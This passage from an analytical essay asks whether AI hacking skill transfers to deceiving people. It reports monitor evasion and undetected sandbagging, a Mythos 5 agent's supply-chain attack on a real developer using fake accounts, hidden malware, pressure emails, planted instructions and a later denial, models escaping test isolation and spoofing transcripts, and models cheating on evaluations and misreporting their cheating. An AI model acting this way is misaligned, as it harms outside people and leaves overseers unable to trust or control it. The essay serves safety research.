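This is a high correlation, but hacking practice has contributed nothing to social skill. To find a more specific link, a researcher would need a good separate measure of general ability. If the correlation between the scores turned out to be 0.80 instead of 0.72, the correlation left over after accounting for general ability (the partial correlation) would be

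(0.80 − 0.72) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²))

or about 0.31. Even this could have another cause. A company that works hard on hacking skill might also work hard on conversation, so its models would be unusually good at both for separate reasons.

Factor analysis extends this reasoning to many tests at once by looking for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for most of the differences in scores. A test loads heavily on a factor if its scores closely follow that factor. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a closely related method to the scores of publicly available language models. A single component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the next components mostly reflected mathematics and programming.

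Their data included tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, but none of reasoning about false beliefs or deceiving anyone. A test of social reasoning would probably load on the same general factor as coding, because social reasoning and coding have both improved as models have grown. This would not be evidence of transfer, since the factor may reflect only the amount of data and computing power that went into each model.

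AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam, a measure of general ability, with how well they resisted attempts to trick them into carrying out malicious requests. Exam scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance, and AISI concluded that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. Like the results of specialised training for persuasion, this suggests that one skill can improve without the other when developers work on it directly, even if the average model gets better at both.

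### Two consecutive models

Comparing two consecutive models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares the two on several kinds of hacking task. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench requires a complete attack in several stages. A smaller set of 22 tasks tests particular skills, including evasion.

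| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved, out of 226 (Irregular) | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded (AISI) | None | 11 of 11 |

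The evasion score hardly changed while every other score rose. Irregular does not define evasion in its published results, but the term usually means avoiding detection by security tools. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 small tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks because it scored 100% on the other two kinds. If finding exploits and staying hidden were one skill, such a large improvement in finding exploits should have brought some improvement in staying hidden. But the task set is small, and evading security tools is different from deceiving people, so this is only modest evidence that the skills are separate.

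OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and developers use AI monitors to check it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. AISI's 2025 report found that models could sometimes do badly on purpose when told to.

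Better concealment does not necessarily mean the model understands its overseers better. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The simplest way to keep a plan out of the chain of thought is not to write it down. A model that can carry out the plan without written reasoning can do this without knowing anything about the reader. It would have to know more about the reader to write a false explanation that a suspicious engineer would believe.

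The trend continued with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An overseer who relies on such reports may wrongly believe a job went smoothly, even if the model isn't trying to mislead her.

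GPT-6 Astra is better at concealment than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it misbehaved less in tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour in the newer model. In a test using difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the model may sometimes recognise tests, and that finding no failures does not prove it is reliable elsewhere. With that caveat, GPT-6 Astra seems less inclined to misbehave despite being better at concealment, so neither trait can be used as a measure of the other.

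### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments that change only a model's training are much better evidence of transfer than comparisons of finished models. Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics. They measured the effect on other reasoning tasks, such as coding, planning and science questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their transferability index compares a model's gain on the other tasks with its gain in mathematics. For example, a model that improved by 20% in mathematics and 5% in planning would have a ratio of about a quarter.

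The training method mattered most. When models learned by imitating worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning, their gains in mathematics mostly did not carry over to other subjects. Models that learned through reinforcement learning improved in other subjects even if they had trained only on mathematics. This held across model sizes and designs. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the models' internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, especially on tasks that did not involve reasoning.

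Exploits suit reinforcement learning because a computer can score them, so the study gives some support to the idea that hacking practice would have broad effects. But part of the advantage of reinforcement learning was that it did less damage to what the models already knew, and a model that keeps its understanding of people while it learns mathematics has not become better at understanding them. None of the tasks tested whether a model could work out what another person believed or how to mislead them. The one conversational task tested whether a model could answer a series of questions about a passage.

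The Among Us results fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes models better at deception, because developers often use it to train models on mathematics and code. However, the 18 models differed in size, developer and many other respects, so the training method may not be the cause.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on its small hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. Researchers outside the leading companies could now compare three copies of such a model: one trained on exploits, one trained on equally hard programming that involves no attack, and one given neither kind of training. The second copy is needed because any hard training might improve planning in general.

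The number of reviews needed would depend on the size of the effect. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 20% of the harmful code changes from the untrained copy and 30% of those from the copy trained on exploits. By a standard calculation, about 290 reviews of each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, this would take about 48 hours per copy. But if reviewers approved 28% of the changes from the copy trained on ordinary programming, only two percentage points would be due to exploits in particular, and detecting that difference would take about 8,000 reviews per copy. Researchers could therefore find out with fairly little reviewing whether technical training helps a model deceive people, but they would need far more to show that practice in breaking things matters in its own right.

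A well-known 2025 experiment with insecure code concerns disposition rather than skill. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference cannot have come from better knowledge of security flaws. It seems to have come from what the examples implied about how the assistant treats people. This suggests that training a model to find flaws for a client who wants to fix them would not have the same result.

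### What models represent internally

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it uses the same internal patterns for code and people. In 2024 Anthropic researchers searched the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. One feature activated on code containing a backdoor and on pictures of devices with hidden cameras. The model had evidently learned something about concealed access or spying that applied to both software and physical objects.

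This finding shows only a shared concept, though it is often taken as a sign of a shared skill. A person can recognise that a rigged cash machine and a forged letter are both tricks without being able to make either. Because hidden cameras are objects, the feature could also respond to them without representing what anybody believed. The evidence for a shared skill would be better if weakening the feature made the model worse at both writing backdoors and deceiving people, but not at everything else. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to this test when they switched off units linked to mental states, but they did not test programming.

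Shi and colleagues expect a model that is strategically deceiving someone to represent what that person believes. Researchers could look for this in an agent that deletes log entries to hide an attack. If the agent represents only which entries trigger which alerts, its skill is technical. If it also represents what an analyst will conclude from the remaining entries, its stealth involves some theory of mind and might be more useful for deceiving other people.

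Tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable on complex tasks. AISI tested probes, simple programs that learn to recognise signs of deliberate underperformance in that activity. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the models' output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. But the probes also became less accurate when a larger model used tools to carry out a more complex task. A hacking agent's work is more like the larger model's task, so if a probe found no sign of deception during an attack, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

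### Separate thresholds for cyberattack and manipulation

AI companies use thresholds to help decide which abilities need special safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High threshold if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

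The framework has no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 version because it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Deceiving overseers comes under a separate heading, "Undermining Safeguards", which also covers colluding with monitoring models and planting flaws in safety code. OpenAI studies this area, like several others, without setting a threshold.

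Other frameworks treat the two abilities more alike. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, which already had one for cyberattacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, lists cyberattack and harmful manipulation as separate risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. However, manipulation in these documents mostly means changing the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people. A model could be very good at deceiving the few engineers who review its work without posing a risk of manipulation on that scale.

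GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached it too. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation, so these two models are not evidence that an AI can become an expert hacker while remaining poor at deception.

OpenAI's framework links the two abilities in one way. If a model reaches a High or Critical threshold and testers discover that it can undermine safeguards, the company has to show that its safeguards will still work. This rule is sensible whether or not the abilities are connected, but a model that hides what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra could when told to, might keep testers from discovering that it can undermine safeguards.

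## What hacking agents did when a person stood in the way

Hacking tests seldom include people, so they rarely show what an agent does when only a person can let it through. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's tests went onto the open internet and tried to deceive real software developers without being asked to. The developers were strangers rather than its overseers, but they could read its code, question it and refuse.

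### The attempt on the maintainer

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an older one. In each run, an agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

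In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and both involved setting up attack tools on outside services. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

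In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent that could not get into the simulated network tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the victim will later install. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it chose two real developers because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. The agent created several false identities and submitted hidden malware to one project in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. It also emailed the developers to press them to approve the change, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the proposal.

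Another GitHub user then publicly pointed out that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, quietly replaced the malware with a different version, and claimed to have fixed a mistake. It also considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change.

AISI did not learn of the agents' unsanctioned activity until the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, this looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, but doing so alerted AISI. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly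 avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

### How much skill the attempt shows

As the one-skill view predicts, the agent started with a technical problem, made deceiving someone a step in its plan, and changed its story when challenged. But the incident cannot show that hacking practice taught the agent to deceive, because nobody ran the same test on a copy without that practice. The model may have learned to pressure a maintainer with fake accounts by reading about the XZ Utils attack.

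The agent responded to the challenge much as an exploit writer responds to a failed attempt, by changing the input and trying again. That is unlikely to work on a person who has just found malware in a proposal.

The agent also chose its targets badly. Neither developer had any connection with the test, so persuading the maintainer would probably not have brought it closer to the flag. The agent had to understand people's circumstances as well as write messages that might sway them, and it misjudged those circumstances before it wrote to anyone.

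The maintainer's refusal is weaker evidence of poor skill, because the agent made one attempt on one person. Even an agent that could persuade one maintainer in three would usually fail on its first attempt. The agent also had days to win trust, whereas the people behind the XZ attack took more than two years.

### Intrusions that went through software

In other intrusions disclosed that month, agents got into real systems without having to persuade anyone. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and communicated through channels they were not supposed to use.

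METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the program that scored the agents' test worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The agents' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agents used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords and reading pages that required no login.

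One of these agents, also running on Mythos 5, did use a kind of disguise, but it did not have to deceive a person. A document in its simulated company told staff to install a software package that did not exist, so the agent published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies whose software automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. One of these scanners leaked its login details, and the agent used them to enter that security company's database.

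The agents in these cases found a way in that did not depend on anyone's approval. The agent found no such opening in the maintainer's project. A few incidents cannot establish a pattern, but these fit the idea that hacking agents turn to people when they run out of technical routes. The difficulty of AISI's task may also have contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. Yet AISI also saw agents go beyond the rules when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

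### Cheating without deceiving anyone

Models commonly break the rules of hacking tests even when no outsider is involved. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used an AI monitor to search records of its cyber tests for out-of-scope or forbidden actions. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. When a set-up mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

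More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI takes this to mean that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. The result is evidence against the assumption that a better hacker will also be more inclined to break rules.

The models also gave unreliable accounts of their own cheating. When AISI asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. Some models acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, which could be an honest misunderstanding of the rules rather than deception. Either way, their answers would mislead an overseer who relied on them.

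### Replaying the attack

In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of the attempt on the maintainer. Both restarted models partway through the task to see whether they would attack. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All the models faced the same situation, so the difference reflects the models rather than their luck in finding a route. However, Mythos 5 had produced the transcript up to that point, and other models may be less likely to continue a plan they did not make.

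AISI's replays, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it knew that its target was a real person. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. AISI took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

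After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task with all 16 edits, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did nearly disappeared for three of the five.

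Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the maintainer was a character invented for the test. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument for this that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such files. In 49%, it treated the maintainer's invitation to contribute as bait. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its world was artificial.

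A lack of general ability is not a good explanation for why the agent mistook real people for fake ones, because weaker models from the same company made fewer of these errors. All the invalid arguments also supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks. They did not have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this.

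Anthropic had found a similar bias in September when it studied the malicious package on PyPI. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the agent had received, without the surrounding story, and they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised such evidence in the results of only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently tell real systems from simulated ones, but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

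Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. When Anthropic replayed the package incident and told Mythos 5 to leave systems outside the task alone, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

These experiments mostly concern the model's disposition, because they measure what it does with evidence it can understand. The bias could also make the model worse at deceiving, since an agent that interprets every sign in favour of its current plan may not notice that a reviewer has stopped believing it.

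### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would attack outsiders. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the instructions named the target in scope. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
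|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

In these runs, an AI model simulated the outside world, including any reviewers, so the figures measure how often models tried to attack, not how well they could deceive people.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because newer models detect when someone is testing them.

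Anthropic's September study offers some evidence that training helps. Adding more exercises on good conduct to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and such reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the bias. In its own simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

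AISI's evidence for test awareness comes from the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends), while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models were much better at this too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Better alignment and test awareness could each explain part of it, and these simulations cannot separate the two, since a model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

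Believing that the world is simulated may have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was not real. Recognising a simulation could raise the measured rate because the model may think that an attack hurts nobody, whereas recognising an alignment test could lower it because the model may expect to be judged for attacking.

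OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target and GPT-5.6 Sol often did. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have treated the attacks as harmless, though they were still outside its authorised task.

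When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they usually cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Greater skill alone could therefore lead the first three to attack more often, so GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than the same score from Opus 5.5.

### Deceiving outsiders and deceiving overseers

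One of the agents in AISI's test lied to strangers to finish the task AISI had given it, which is not in itself scheming. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. AISI's agent drew attention to itself by using Tor, but that is weak evidence of whether it could have hidden from AISI, because it may have thought its actions were allowed and seen no reason to hide.

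An agent can mislead an overseer without trying. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and they would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as saying that its internal systems would have flagged the attempt on the maintainer immediately.

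An agent can easily mislead a monitor that accepts the agent's account of its situation, and it needs no theory of mind to do so. It only has to write down a wrong conclusion that makes its actions look harmless. Skill at breaking software matters little here, and a biased but otherwise honest model could get past such a monitor more easily than one that lies carefully and knows the targets are real.

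Anthropic found a small sign that Mythos 5 admitted less when its operators might read its answers. When investigators paused the package incident and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers. When they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read, the figure rose to 27%. But Anthropic does not consider the difference between the two figures large, and it found that the phrasing of a question could also change the answers.

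The strongest hint that agents misled overseers comes from OpenAI's incident, where noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators depend on transcripts to learn what agents did, so a false one can mislead them. But forging a transcript is closer to the technical work of hiding activity from logs than to lying in response to an investigator's questions.

METR also agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and AISI has been sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, but neither review seems to have appeared yet. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and revised how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
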